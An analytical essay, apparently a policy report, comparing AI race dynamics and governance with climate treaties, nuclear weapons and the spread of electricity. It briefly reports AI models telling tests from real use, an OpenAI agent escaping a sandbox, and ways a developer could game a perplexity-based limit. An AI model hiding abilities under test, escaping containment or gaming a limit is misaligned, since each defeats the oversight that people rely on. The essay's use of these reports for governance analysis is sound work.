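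The racing laboratories depart from that pace for two reasons. Each counts only its own share of the danger it creates, as a polluter does, and each wants to beat the others to a commercial prize. The second reason has no close equivalent in climate change, because countries gain nothing by emitting carbon dioxide before their neighbours do. Gan finds that removing the contest would by itself close more than 90 per cent of the gap in risk. His averages imply that making each laboratory bear the full danger would by itself close about 60 per cent. These figures assume a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe at full speed. If the chance is 25 per cent, removing the contest would close 69 per cent of the gap, and making each laboratory bear the full danger would close about 81 per cent. The laboratories' failure to count the full danger, which they share with polluters, therefore matters more than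 Gan's emphasis on the contest suggests.

These figures illustrate a scenario and are not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of the contest so that racing laboratories would spend half their compute on research. A more robust result is that one laboratory's restraint achieves much less than a common rule, because its competitors slow down only partly. The White House Accord calls for company audits but sets no limit on speed, so in his model it does not slow the race.

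### When a race is a prisoner's dilemma

People often describe both climate talks and the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by breaking an agreement whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both kept it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) presents the usual case for racing in this form before rejecting it. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race between states to build superintelligence is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races. The difference is very important for diplomacy because a promise to stop is useless in a one-off prisoner's dilemma unless someone can enforce it, while in a trust dilemma each side wants to keep the promise as long as it is confident the other will.

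A small calculation shows what separates them. Suppose that winning the race with an AI that stays under control is worth W to a country, that a catastrophe would cost it D, and that whoever builds the AI loses control with probability q. If both countries hold back, neither gains nor loses anything. A country that secretly breaks the agreement expects (1 − q)W − qD. This is positive, and cheating is tempting, only if

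q < W / (W + D).

The dividing line is at 10 per cent if a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and at 1 per cent if it is 99 times as bad. The countries face a prisoner's dilemma below the line and a trust dilemma above it.

Advocates of racing usually reply that letting a rival win would be disastrous. The formula leaves out how bad losing the race would be, because that makes no difference to a country whose rival is holding back. But it does affect how confident a country must be that its rival will hold back. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance of losing control, which would be nine times as bad as winning is good, and the rivals have equal chances of winning if both race. If losing the race is as bad as winning is good, a country should hold back when it thinks the other is at least 44 per cent likely to do so. If losing is five times as bad, that threshold rises to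 71 per cent. The advocates are therefore right that fear of losing makes agreement harder, but it does not turn a trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma.

A stronger objection is that rivals may disagree about the danger. If one government puts the risk at 2 per cent, it will want to race whatever the other does. The other may put the risk at 20 per cent, but once it expects its rival to race, its best choice is to race too. One optimistic government is therefore enough to start a race, much as one country acting alone (a "free driver") could cool the planet through geoengineering. Persuading the more optimistic government that the danger is larger than it thinks may achieve more than drafting a better treaty.

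Someone still more optimistic may see no dilemma, as in a game called Deadlock, where both sides prefer racing together to stopping together. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) used payoffs of this type with human players. In each round, two players who both developed unsafely earned 2 points each, and two who both developed safely earned 1. Over the whole game, two players who were always safe could expect 59 points each, while two who were always unsafe could expect 68, multiplied by their chance of escaping disaster. Racing was therefore the better joint policy until the risk of disaster passed about 13 per cent. Players who had fallen behind chose the unsafe option more often, which suggests that the laggards in a race may need more watching than the leaders. However, disaster struck only the player who had taken the risks, so the experiment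 is weak evidence of how people behave when everyone shares the danger.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models when two profit-seeking companies that share a danger would slow capability research, without a government forcing them, so that safety research can catch up. Its background is Amodei's call in September 2026 for "pacing the frontier" in this way, which Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk soon supported. In the model, each company chooses its speed at every moment and can pause. A safety threshold rises steadily as safety research advances. Once the leading company's capability is above the threshold, both companies risk a disaster that would end their profits for good.

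If the danger above the threshold is low, the companies race. If it is high, only pacing can last as an equilibrium (a situation in which neither company gains by changing course alone). At intermediate levels of danger, the companies may race or pace, depending on what each expects the other to do. Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain because the companies lose less by waiting. But a race remains possible even when safety research advances almost as fast as the companies can develop AI.

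The model also shows that secrecy makes breaking an agreement more attractive, because a company that can hide its progress until it releases an AI system can build a larger lead before its competitor responds. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) finds that companies that would stop if and only if their rivals did may keep going when they cannot monitor one another well, each hoping the others will give up first. Secrecy is a serious obstacle to pacing AI development by voluntary agreement, since the leading laboratories may already have stronger systems than the ones they sell.

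One clear advantage AI has over climate change is that only a few companies, in two countries, compete at the frontier. Barrett's chapter explains that a group can hold an agreement together by threatening to abandon it if a member cheats, but only if carrying out the threat would not hurt the other members too much. Two countries that share a polluted lake can make this threat credibly, but nearly two hundred countries cannot, because the rest would harm themselves by polluting more in response to one cheater. AI's advantage will shrink if many more developers become able to build dangerous models, and in Gan's model adding laboratories gives each one a stronger incentive to race.

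### Known and unknown thresholds

Climate negotiations would be easier if everyone knew exactly how much warming would cause a catastrophe. A country that was confident the others would do their part would then want to do its own, because its contribution could be what prevented the catastrophe. The IPCC cannot rule out tipping points, such as much faster melting of the Antarctic ice sheet, but nobody knows exactly how much warming would trigger them.

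Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested how much this matters. They divided 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany into 40 groups of ten, without mentioning the climate. Each student received €31, of which €11 was for buying poker chips to contribute to the group. The first ten chips cost 10 cents each and the next ten cost €1 each. Each chip contributed paid every member of the group 5 cents, but if the group contributed too few, every member lost a large sum. Before buying, the students proposed a group target and pledged individual contributions, but neither was binding.

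In the simplest version, the group needed 150 chips, and each member would lose €15 if it fell short. If everyone bought 15 chips, each student finished with €32.50. A student who bought none while the others each bought 15 finished with €22.75, so nobody had a reason to cheat as long as they trusted the rest. In other versions, a spinning wheel determined the threshold, the size of the loss or both after the students had bought their chips.

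| Threshold | Loss per student | Average contribution | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 chips | €15 | 150.9 chips | 8 of 10 |
| 150 chips | €10–20 | 155.5 chips | 10 of 10 |
| 100–200 chips | €15 | 77.2 chips | 0 of 10 |
| 100–200 chips | €10–20 | 79.9 chips | 0 of 10 |

Uncertainty about the size of the loss did not reduce cooperation, but uncertainty about the threshold destroyed it. When the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, each extra chip in that range reduced the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which was worth 15 cents to the student who bought it. With the usual 5 cents, the student gained 20 cents from a chip that cost €1. The same chip was worth €2 to the ten students together, so the game was a prisoner's dilemma again.

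When the students knew the threshold, 98 per cent of them contributed at least what they had pledged. Two groups failed, each because one member gave much less than promised. When the threshold was uncertain, students proposed higher targets and pledged slightly more, but about four in five gave less than they had pledged.

A follow-up by Barrett and Dannenberg, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested how much uncertainty makes cooperation fail. At the prices above, an expensive chip pays for itself only if the range of possible thresholds is narrower than about 16 chips. The results matched this closely. When the threshold could be anywhere between 145 and 155, 40 per cent of groups avoided disaster, but none did when it could be anywhere between 140 and 160.

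*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) reports a more realistic version of the game, in which groups of six contributed over ten rounds. Ninety per cent of groups reached $120 when they knew it was the threshold, compared with 30 per cent when the threshold could be anywhere between zero and $240. Halfway through, some groups learned that the threshold was between $108 and $132. Their contributions rose, and 70 per cent reached $120, although with ten groups in each version the difference in success rates could be due to chance. A vaguer warning had little effect.

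The students played for small sums and had to build up a total together, whereas a single AI developer could cross a dangerous threshold alone. If every developer knew that a given level of capability would certainly cause a disaster, none would want to reach it, and they would hardly need an agreement. But nobody knows where such a level is, or whether there is one. Each new model then brings its developer a definite profit and adds an uncertain amount to a danger that everyone shares, which puts developers in much the same position as the students who kept their euros.

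Knowing where the threshold lies might not stop companies from crossing it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, both companies know exactly where safety ends, and they still race past it if the danger just beyond is small. To restrain developers, researchers would therefore have to show roughly where control is likely to fail and that the danger rises steeply from there. A warning that control might fail sometime in the next few generations of models is probably too vague to change what any developer does.

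## Time scale, measurement and agreement on the evidence

Researchers would need time to make a warning about AI more precise, and they have much less of it than climate researchers had. Hardly any time was needed for nuclear weapons, because the bombing of Hiroshima showed in one morning that the bomb worked.

Charles Keeling, an American chemist, began measuring carbon dioxide on Mauna Loa in Hawaii in 1958. The readings continue today, and each new one makes the old ones more useful because neither the gas nor the physics has changed. In its first report, in 1990, the IPCC still could not separate the warming people had caused from natural variation. It found a "discernible human influence" in 1995 and called that influence unequivocal in 2021, after scientists had studied the same atmosphere for three more decades.

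The American government secretly tested its first atomic bomb in July 1945 and dropped one on Hiroshima on 6 August. The city estimates that about 140,000 people had died there by the end of the year. After Hiroshima, no government doubted that the weapon worked. Stalin put the Soviet bomb project on an emergency footing within two weeks, so the shared evidence sped up the arms race. Washington and Moscow agreed about what the bomb could do, but they still failed to agree on the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy.

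A frontier model is often out of date before outsiders have studied it properly. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Anthropic recently published charts ending with three unreleased models, dated August, September and November 2026. AI's effects on the economy come more slowly, because firms take years to reorganise, but a developer has to judge whether a model is dangerous before releasing it. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the result an "evidence dilemma". Governments may lock in rules that don't work if they act early, or leave people exposed to harm if they wait for proof.

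According to the same report, AI models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability may not show up in a test. Climate scientists never had this problem, because measuring carbon dioxide doesn't change how it behaves.

Everyone interpreted Hiroshima in the same way, but no AI event has produced such agreement, and probably only a disaster would. In September 2026 OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models after an AI agent escaped from a sandbox, a closed environment for experiments. The company says the pause came "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). But outsiders depend largely on OpenAI's account of what happened, and they can interpret the escape as a sign of dangerous autonomy or of a badly built sandbox.

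### What the tonne makes possible

Climate negotiators have an agreed unit of measurement, which is a great advantage over anyone who wants to limit AI. They count every greenhouse gas in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, the amount of carbon dioxide that would trap as much heat over a century. Under the Paris Agreement's reporting rules, a tonne of methane counts as 28 tonnes of carbon dioxide and a tonne of nitrous oxide as 265.

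Countries usually calculate their emissions rather than measuring the gas directly. They multiply the coal they burn, or the cattle they keep, by a standard emission factor and add up the results to produce a national inventory, which others can check against the country's fuel statistics. The European Union can then promise to cut net emissions to 55 per cent below their 1990 level by 2030, and everyone knows what would count as keeping the promise. Having a common unit also makes it possible to put a price on emissions. A power station can buy a permit from a cement works in another country because a tonne from one does the same damage as a tonne from the other.

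The unit for greenhouse gases, the tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent, is partly a convention. Over 20 years, a tonne of methane traps roughly 80 times as much heat as a tonne of carbon dioxide. Over a century the ratio is much lower, because methane breaks down in about a decade, and leaking gas pipes therefore look much less urgent. Governments can still use the unit because they all use the same conversion table, and because scientists have measured how carbon dioxide relates to the harm. A crude unit for AI could also be useful, as long as its relation to the danger stayed fairly stable.

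### Counting operations

The unit that legislators have used so far is training compute, counted in operations such as single additions and multiplications. The American executive order of 2023 set its main threshold at 10^26 operations, and California's law on frontier models uses the same number. The European Union's AI Act uses 10^25. A common approximation for the compute C of a training run is

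C ≈ 6ND,

where N is the number of weights the model uses for each token and D is the number of tokens in its training data. A model that used 500 billion weights would reach 10^26 operations after about 33 trillion tokens.

A developer can calculate how much compute a training run will use before it starts, and an inspector could check that figure against the number of chips and the electricity they used. A compute threshold also leaves almost all universities and small companies alone, because they cannot afford to reach it. No other proposed unit gives such early notice with so little argument about how to measure it.

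The 10^26 threshold becomes a less reliable measure of capability every year. When the executive order appeared, 10^26 operations was about five times the estimated compute used to train GPT-4, and the threshold was meant to cover the next generation of models. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, has now disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations each to train, and many took far less. 机器之心 reports that these include models that advanced the frontier. California also counts the compute for later fine-tuning, which may bring some models back above its threshold. But a rule designed to cover the most capable models may now miss some of them, while still covering larger, less capable models that raise no concern.

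Training compute also leaves out the computing power a model uses when it answers. Bengio and colleagues report that developers have improved results on difficult problems by letting models work through more intermediate steps before answering. Two companies could run the same model and get quite different abilities, depending on how much computing power they used for each answer.

Training operations also do not add up the way tonnes of emissions do, because ten runs of 10^25 operations do not produce a model as capable as one run of 10^26. A national inventory of compute would show the size of a country's AI industry, but a country could halve its total and still train the most dangerous model in the world.

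### Perplexity as a limit

OpenAI has proposed measuring the model instead of the effort that went into it. On 22 November 2026 its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued for a measure called perplexity. Before a developer teaches a model to answer questions or write programs, it trains the model to predict the next token in an enormous collection of text, a stage called pretraining. Perplexity shows how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. If the model gave probability q_t to the token that actually came next at position t, its average error over n tokens is

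L = −(1/n) Σ ln q_t.

L is the log-perplexity, or pretraining loss, and lower values are better. The perplexity is e^L. A perplexity of 2 means the model is on average as uncertain as someone guessing between two equally likely tokens.

Pachocki thinks that most of modern AI's abilities come from this one process, and that later techniques mostly harness them. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes his forecast that further "transformative capabilities" will appear as log-perplexity on OpenAI's test reaches about 0.68 to 0.7, a perplexity of about 2. Pachocki does not know what those capabilities will be. He wants developers to agree on a first limit and not to cross it until they reach a concrete milestone in monitoring AI, such as a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning.

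Altman and Brockman took up the idea on 30 November, proposing that limits on how far AI may exceed human ability should loosen as safety methods improve, and that a developer should have to show it has adequate safeguards before passing each limit. They called perplexity the "closest approximation of model IQ". But as Constantin notes, they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. A climate treaty with the same gaps would name a unit for measuring emissions but have no set limit and no means of enforcing one.

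Four days later Anthropic's chief science officer replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), publishing the company's own loss curve and offering to work on shared measures. Kaplan agrees that loss is an excellent research tool, partly because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he thinks it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. He notes that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and whatever earned a high score is strengthened. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that Anthropic sees two problems with a limit on pretraining. Companies would have a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which carries its own safety risks, and they could use the waiting time to find better ways to train models.

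Loss can fail to reflect large gains in capability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general index of capability, according to Lorica. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A perplexity limit set in 2023 just below GPT-4's score would therefore have permitted nearly everything OpenAI released until the end of 2025.

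In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to estimate how much a cap would slow progress. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability rose about half as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 per cent. A cap would halve the speed of progress at best. Ivanov doubts the figure applies to closed models. It also comes from a period when no company was under a cap, and a company unable to improve its pretraining would surely put more money into everything else.

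The companies cannot yet compare their scores either. Suppose two models are equally good at predicting a passage, with errors that add up to 100. If one model's software cuts the passage into 100 tokens, its average error is 1.0. The other model looks much better if its software cuts the same passage into 130 tokens, because its average error is then 0.77. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so Anthropic would reach a single limit on error per token first. This problem is no worse than converting methane emissions into their carbon dioxide equivalent. An independent body could choose a secret set of texts and measure each model's error per character on them.

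Cheating is harder to rule out. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a very capable model that never produces the letter Z. It gives every Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite and it appears to be the weakest model ever built. Auditors would catch that trick, but they would need to read a company's training code and data to catch subtler ones. Scores can mislead even when no one cheats. On a test with two options, a model that is right 90 per cent of the time but always assigns its answer a probability of 99.9 per cent has a log-perplexity of about 0.69. One that is right 80 per cent of the time and always assigns its answer a probability of 80 per cent gets a better (lower) score of 0.50. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) makes the general point that a more confident model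 needs a matching rise in accuracy to get a better score.

Larsen and colleagues also worry that researchers at companies waiting at a limit would keep finding better training methods without using them, so whoever broke the agreement, or stole the methods, could catch up very quickly. By contrast, a country that stays within its carbon budget does not build up a hidden stock of emissions that it can release all at once. Larsen and colleagues would add limits on the research itself, but they support the proposal anyway because delay is worth something even if companies later make up part of the lost ground.

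| Unit | What someone has to measure | Do amounts add up? | Relation to the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent | Fuel burned, cattle kept and similar activities | Yes | About 0.45°C per 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide |
| Training compute | Chips and hours | Only within one training run | Changes as training methods improve |
| Perplexity | Predictions of unseen text | No | Unknown, and later training changes it |

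The most serious gap is in the last column. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longstanding critic of AI development, as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss. A negotiator who agrees to cut a gigatonne of emissions knows roughly how much warming that prevents, but nobody can say what a fall in log-perplexity from 0.70 to 0.68 would do. A limit at 0.70 would give developers the kind of clear line that helped students cooperate in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments, but the students also knew that crossing it would leave them worse off.

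The speed of AI progress makes all this harder. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) examined the scores of 13 OpenAI models and found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. OpenAI's models would have taken 11 months to move through Pachocki's window at the old pace, but would take about seven weeks at the new one. Diplomats usually need longer than that to agree on an agenda. The acceleration may be partly an artefact, as Toby Ord suspects, because OpenAI tested its models on a small sample of its own code, a test that nobody else can repeat.

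Perplexity looks more useful for recording progress than for setting limits. If each company measured it in the same way for years, the scores would be AI's closest equivalent to Keeling's curve. They would show whether progress was speeding up, even if nobody could predict what the next model would be able to do.

### Approval line by line

Even with a common unit, governments would still need someone they trust to interpret the evidence. The IPCC does this for climate change. Scientists in its working groups review the published literature on the physics of the climate, the effects of warming and ways to limit it, but the IPCC does no research of its own. The scientists then condense each report into a summary for policymakers, which representatives of 195 governments approve line by line. The scientists can refuse wording that their chapters do not support. A full cycle takes five to seven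 years, according to *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024), a Carnegie Endowment paper.

The approval sessions are slow and often tedious, but they make the summaries politically useful. A government that has accepted every sentence cannot easily dismiss the findings when it next negotiates over emissions. The process also makes the summaries less candid. Pouget and colleagues mention the accusation that the IPCC has made overly optimistic predictions for the sake of political compromise. They add that later bodies with a similar design have not gained the same standing.

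The IPCC model worked for climate change because most of the important evidence was public and a six-year-old finding was usually still true. AI meets neither condition well. An AI panel that finished a six-year cycle in 2026 would have planned its chapters about two years before ChatGPT was released. Its authors could have updated the text, but 195 governments would then have had to approve the updates.

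Even a fast report has trouble keeping up with AI development. Cotra and Denain date the sharp acceleration in OpenAI's pretraining to February 2026, but the public learned of it nine months later, when OpenAI chose to publish its figures. A panel restricted to peer-reviewed papers would have had to wait even longer. That February, Bengio and colleagues wrote that improvements were coming increasingly from techniques applied after a model's initial training, which was a fair reading of the public evidence. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* had gone further and described the great era of gains from larger pretraining runs as over.

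The *International AI Safety Report* leaves governments out of the writing. It grew out of Britain's 2023 AI summit, and Yoshua Bengio chairs it with support from Britain's AI Security Institute. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated people to a panel that gives technical feedback, but the writers have full discretion over the content. Companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI also reviewed drafts. The report lists China among the nominating countries, but not the United States.

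The UN has its own body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The General Assembly created it in August 2025 and, over American objections, appointed its 40 members in February 2026. The members serve as individuals and are supposed to deliver a summary report every year. Bengio and colleagues narrowed their 2026 edition to risks at the frontier, partly to complement the UN panel's broader work.

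Having two bodies is close to what Pouget and colleagues recommended in 2024. They argued that no single body could be fast, rigorous and acceptable to everyone. Many poorer countries care more about missing the benefits of AI than about its gravest dangers, so a report has to cover both to win their support, which makes it slower and more open to dispute. A narrow report by independent scientists can come out every year and discuss uncertain forecasts that governments would argue over. Pouget and colleagues wanted the two bodies to exchange findings without depending on each other, so that a diplomatic quarrel at the UN could not delay the scientists' report.

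The UN panel differs in one important respect from the plan proposed by Pouget and colleagues. They wanted governments to help write the UN's report, as they do at the IPCC, because people who have negotiated a text together are more likely to act on it. They warned that a purely scientific process at the UN might dilute the treatment of risks without gaining the legitimacy that negotiation brings. The panel the UN created does not ask governments to approve its findings. It resembles the UN's committee on the effects of atomic radiation, set up in 1955 when people were worried about fallout from bomb tests. Governments supply that committee with data and comment on its drafts but do not approve them. Pouget and colleagues thought this lighter arrangement suited radiation, a fairly stable science, better than AI. The two AI reports that now exist can appear quickly, but governments would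 not find it hard to disown either of them.

Neither body can make a company hand over its data. Pouget and colleagues suggest that trusted intermediaries collect confidential results from companies and pass on a filtered or anonymous version. Companies might cooperate in return for legal protection, or because a law required them to report. This would help more than changing the approval procedure, because a panel cannot assess results that companies have not shared.

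### Disputes that lasted

Governments reached agreements on climate change while estimates of future warming were still very uncertain, which people who find the evidence on AI too unsettled for an agreement tend to overlook. In 1979 an American committee estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would eventually warm the planet by 1.5 to 4.5°C. The IPCC gave the same range in 2013 and narrowed it in 2021. By then governments had negotiated the climate convention of 1992, the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement, without knowing whether a doubling would cause 1.5°C of warming or three times as much.

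The climate record also gives little reason to expect a scientific panel to produce action. Carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have risen by more than 60 per cent since the IPCC's first report. Governments approved the panel's summaries line by line, but their countries kept burning coal because better evidence did not remove the incentive to free-ride.

Evidence might achieve more with AI than with climate change, because a government that concluded the danger was large would have a selfish reason to hold back if its rivals did too. The IPCC could not give such a reason to a country that depended on oil exports. But rival governments would all have to trust the evidence and receive it while the models it described were still in use.

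Pouget and colleagues call shared scientific understanding a precondition for progress on problems like climate change. Ozone depletion is a partial exception. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before scientists had confirmed what was causing the hole over Antarctica. The first cuts were modest, and governments deepened them within three years as evidence accumulated.

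## Electricity as a precedent

Like AI, electricity is something people buy because it is useful almost everywhere, which makes it a much better precedent than nuclear weapons or greenhouse gases. "AI is the new electricity" has become a common saying. People who make this comparison usually expect AI to change the economy over decades, and some expect it to need little more than rules like those that made wiring and appliances safe. Engineers could see from the start that electric motors worked, but about forty years passed before much benefit appeared in the productivity statistics.

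### From shafts to motors

In a typical American factory of 1880, one steam engine or water wheel drove every machine. It turned metal shafts that hung from the ceiling along the length of each floor, and leather belts carried the power down to the machines. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, describes the drawbacks. The shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop the entire factory. Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. The belts between floors ran through holes in the ceiling that let fire spread.

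Thomas Edison began selling electric power in 1882, and factories probably first used it to drive machinery a year later. At first, owners replaced the steam engine with a motor and kept everything else, including the shafts and belts that carried power to the machines. Electricity let a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, use power from a dam upriver, but a single motor in the basement still turned the shafts for 1,200 looms.

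In the 1890s some owners began grouping machines, giving each group its own motor and a short shaft. General Electric's plant in Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors spread over perhaps 40 departments, and any department could stop its motor when it had no work. Group drive typically cut coal use by 20 to 25 per cent. But fuel was only about 0.5 to 3 per cent of production costs, so the saving lowered total costs by less than 1 per cent.

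The large gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor, an arrangement called unit drive. It usually cost somewhat more to install than group drive, because every motor had to be powerful enough for its machine's heaviest work. But with the shafts gone, owners could place machines in the order the work was done and run cranes through the space the belts had filled. In 1901 F. B. Crocker, an engineering professor, summarised reports that electric drive often raised output by 20 to 30 per cent with the same floor space, machinery and workers. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have switched even if the motors had needed several times as much power as the shafts.

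The economic historian Paul David made this history famous among economists. He reports in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (2000) that electric motors supplied well under 0.5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories at the end of the 1880s. The table adds Devine's figures for 1909 and 1929.

| Year | Electric share of the power driving machinery in American factories |
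|---|---|
| 1889 | Well under 0.5% |
| 1899 | About 5% |
| 1904 | About 11% |
| 1909 | 25% |
| 1929 | About 78% |

According to the statistics Devine uses, American factories increased their output by 64 per cent between 1919 and 1929, with about 5 per cent fewer hours of work and only 8 per cent more capital. Over the previous forty years, their output per unit of capital had fallen by half. David found that the surge in productivity was strongly associated with the spread of unit drive, although factories were also mechanising the movement of materials in those years.

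David blamed the long delay mainly on existing factories. In a passage quoted in *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, he explains that it was unprofitable to replace still-serviceable plants designed for steam or water power. Electricity was also slow to become cheap. Its real price fell by only 1.3 per cent a year between 1892 and 1902, then by 6.8 per cent a year over the next decade, and by 10 per cent a year from 1912 to 1920.

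Even after adoption is under way, the largest effect on productivity growth comes late. Suppose that a share f of factories has adopted a method that lowers costs by a fraction a. Average costs are then 1 − af times their old level, and productivity grows at a rate of

a(df/dt) / (1 − af).

If adoption follows the usual S-shaped (logistic) curve, this rate is highest when

f = (1 − √(1 − a)) / a.

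David notes that a cost-saving technology has its greatest effect on productivity growth only after adoption passes 50 per cent. For a method that cuts costs by 25 per cent, the effect peaks when about 54 per cent of factories have adopted it. American factories reached that stage in the 1920s.

### How long the next lag might be

David first compared the dynamo with the computer in about 1990, when economists were puzzled that computers had done so little for productivity. He argued that it was too soon to be disappointed, and American productivity growth did pick up later in the decade. He later calculated that unit-drive motors had spread through factories at 26.2 per cent a year between 1899 and 1914, and computers through the economy at 26.4 per cent a year between 1979 and 1997. But he warned that such a close match was more likely to be a coincidence than a sign of the same process,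 and that it could not be used to predict how quickly computers would spread in future.

In *Artificial intelligence as a general-purpose technology* (2021), the economic historian Nicholas Crafts compared steam, electricity and computing. He found long delays in each case, but shorter ones for later technologies. The approximate dates below show the pattern.

| Technology | Starting point | Largest effect on productivity growth | Approximate lag |
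|---|---|---|---|
| Steam | James Watt's patent, 1769 | Britain, after 1850 | 80 years |
| Electricity | Edison's first power sales, 1882 | United States, 1920s | 40 years |
| Computing | The microprocessor, 1971 | United States, from the mid-1990s | 25 years |

If the lag roughly halved again, AI's would be about 12 years. The surge would arrive around 2034 if the lag is counted from the release of ChatGPT in 2022, but it should already have started if the count begins in 2012, when neural networks began to win image-recognition contests. Three cases are too few to support a forecast, and the result depends heavily on the starting date. But they suggest that forty years is a poor default for AI, even if one accepts the comparison with electricity.

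### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the Princeton computer scientists who doubt that non-proliferation can gain more than a few months, base their view of AI on this history. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they predict that AI will transform the economy over decades. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can keep under control and that its effects will depend on how institutions adopt it. They also count electricity and the internet as normal, so the term does not imply that AI will be unimportant.

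They separate activities that run at different speeds. Researchers invent methods, such as large language models, and companies turn those methods into applications. People and organisations then adopt the applications and change how they work. The essay places most of the delay in diffusion, the wider social process of adoption. A company can release a new model to everyone in an afternoon, but its users still have to change their habits and learn when not to trust it.

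Diffusion is slowest in fields such as medicine, where mistakes are especially harmful. Epic, an American health software company, produced a tool to predict sepsis that looked accurate in its own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. The tool relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so some of its apparent accuracy came from diagnoses doctors had already made. Narayanan and Kapoor also compare driverless cars with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. Both improved through practice, but AlphaZero needed a few hours and the cars needed more than two decades, because it is unsafe to let a car learn by crashing.

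The essay cites an August 2024 survey in which 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI. Most used it rarely, so it was involved in only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours, and the estimated gain in labour productivity was 0.125 to 0.875 per cent. Judged by the number of users, AI was already close to the midpoint of the adoption curve, where productivity growth should be near its peak, but judged by working hours, adoption had barely started. Hours are probably the better guide, much as David found that unit-drive motors explained productivity better than total electric power.

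These figures are more than two years old, and more than a billion people now use AI. But the same survey's estimates suggest that even a large increase in hours of use would, by itself, raise productivity only modestly. They imply that people were about a quarter more productive while using AI. If AI were used in a quarter of all working hours, with the same benefit per hour, labour productivity would rise by about 6 per cent in total. In American factories, output per hour rose by 72 per cent between 1919 and 1929. An employee who uses a chatbot to write the same reports a little faster is roughly like a factory owner who bought a motor but kept the shafts.

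### AI in AI research

The clearest evidence of faster change comes from the AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, measures how much research the company's AI agents complete without human help. The table shows the results as reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

| Time a person would need | Completed without help, March 2026 | Completed without help, October 2026 |
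|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

From August to mid-October, the agents succeeded without help on 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but on only 25 per cent of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, so the figures do not isolate improvements in ability. The researchers still clearly find the agents valuable. The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices in October, 62 per cent more than in September. Asked a hypothetical question, the median researcher said they would give up 40 per cent of their team's staff to keep the agents.

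In September, OpenAI reported that its agents produced more than three days of research output for every day its human researchers worked (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that the figure measures how much work the company hands to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. It does not mean that research goes four times as fast, and people still decide what needs doing.

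A simple formula, known in computing as Amdahl's law, shows why the remaining human work matters so much. If agents do a share s of the work k times as fast as people, and the rest takes as long as before, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1 / (1 − s + s/k).

If agents did half the work of research ten times as fast, research would go only about 1.8 times as fast. If they did 90 per cent of it at that speed, research would go 5.3 times as fast. By the same arithmetic, cheaper power was almost irrelevant to factory owners, because power was a small part of their costs. But progress can also speed up sharply as agents take over the last human tasks.

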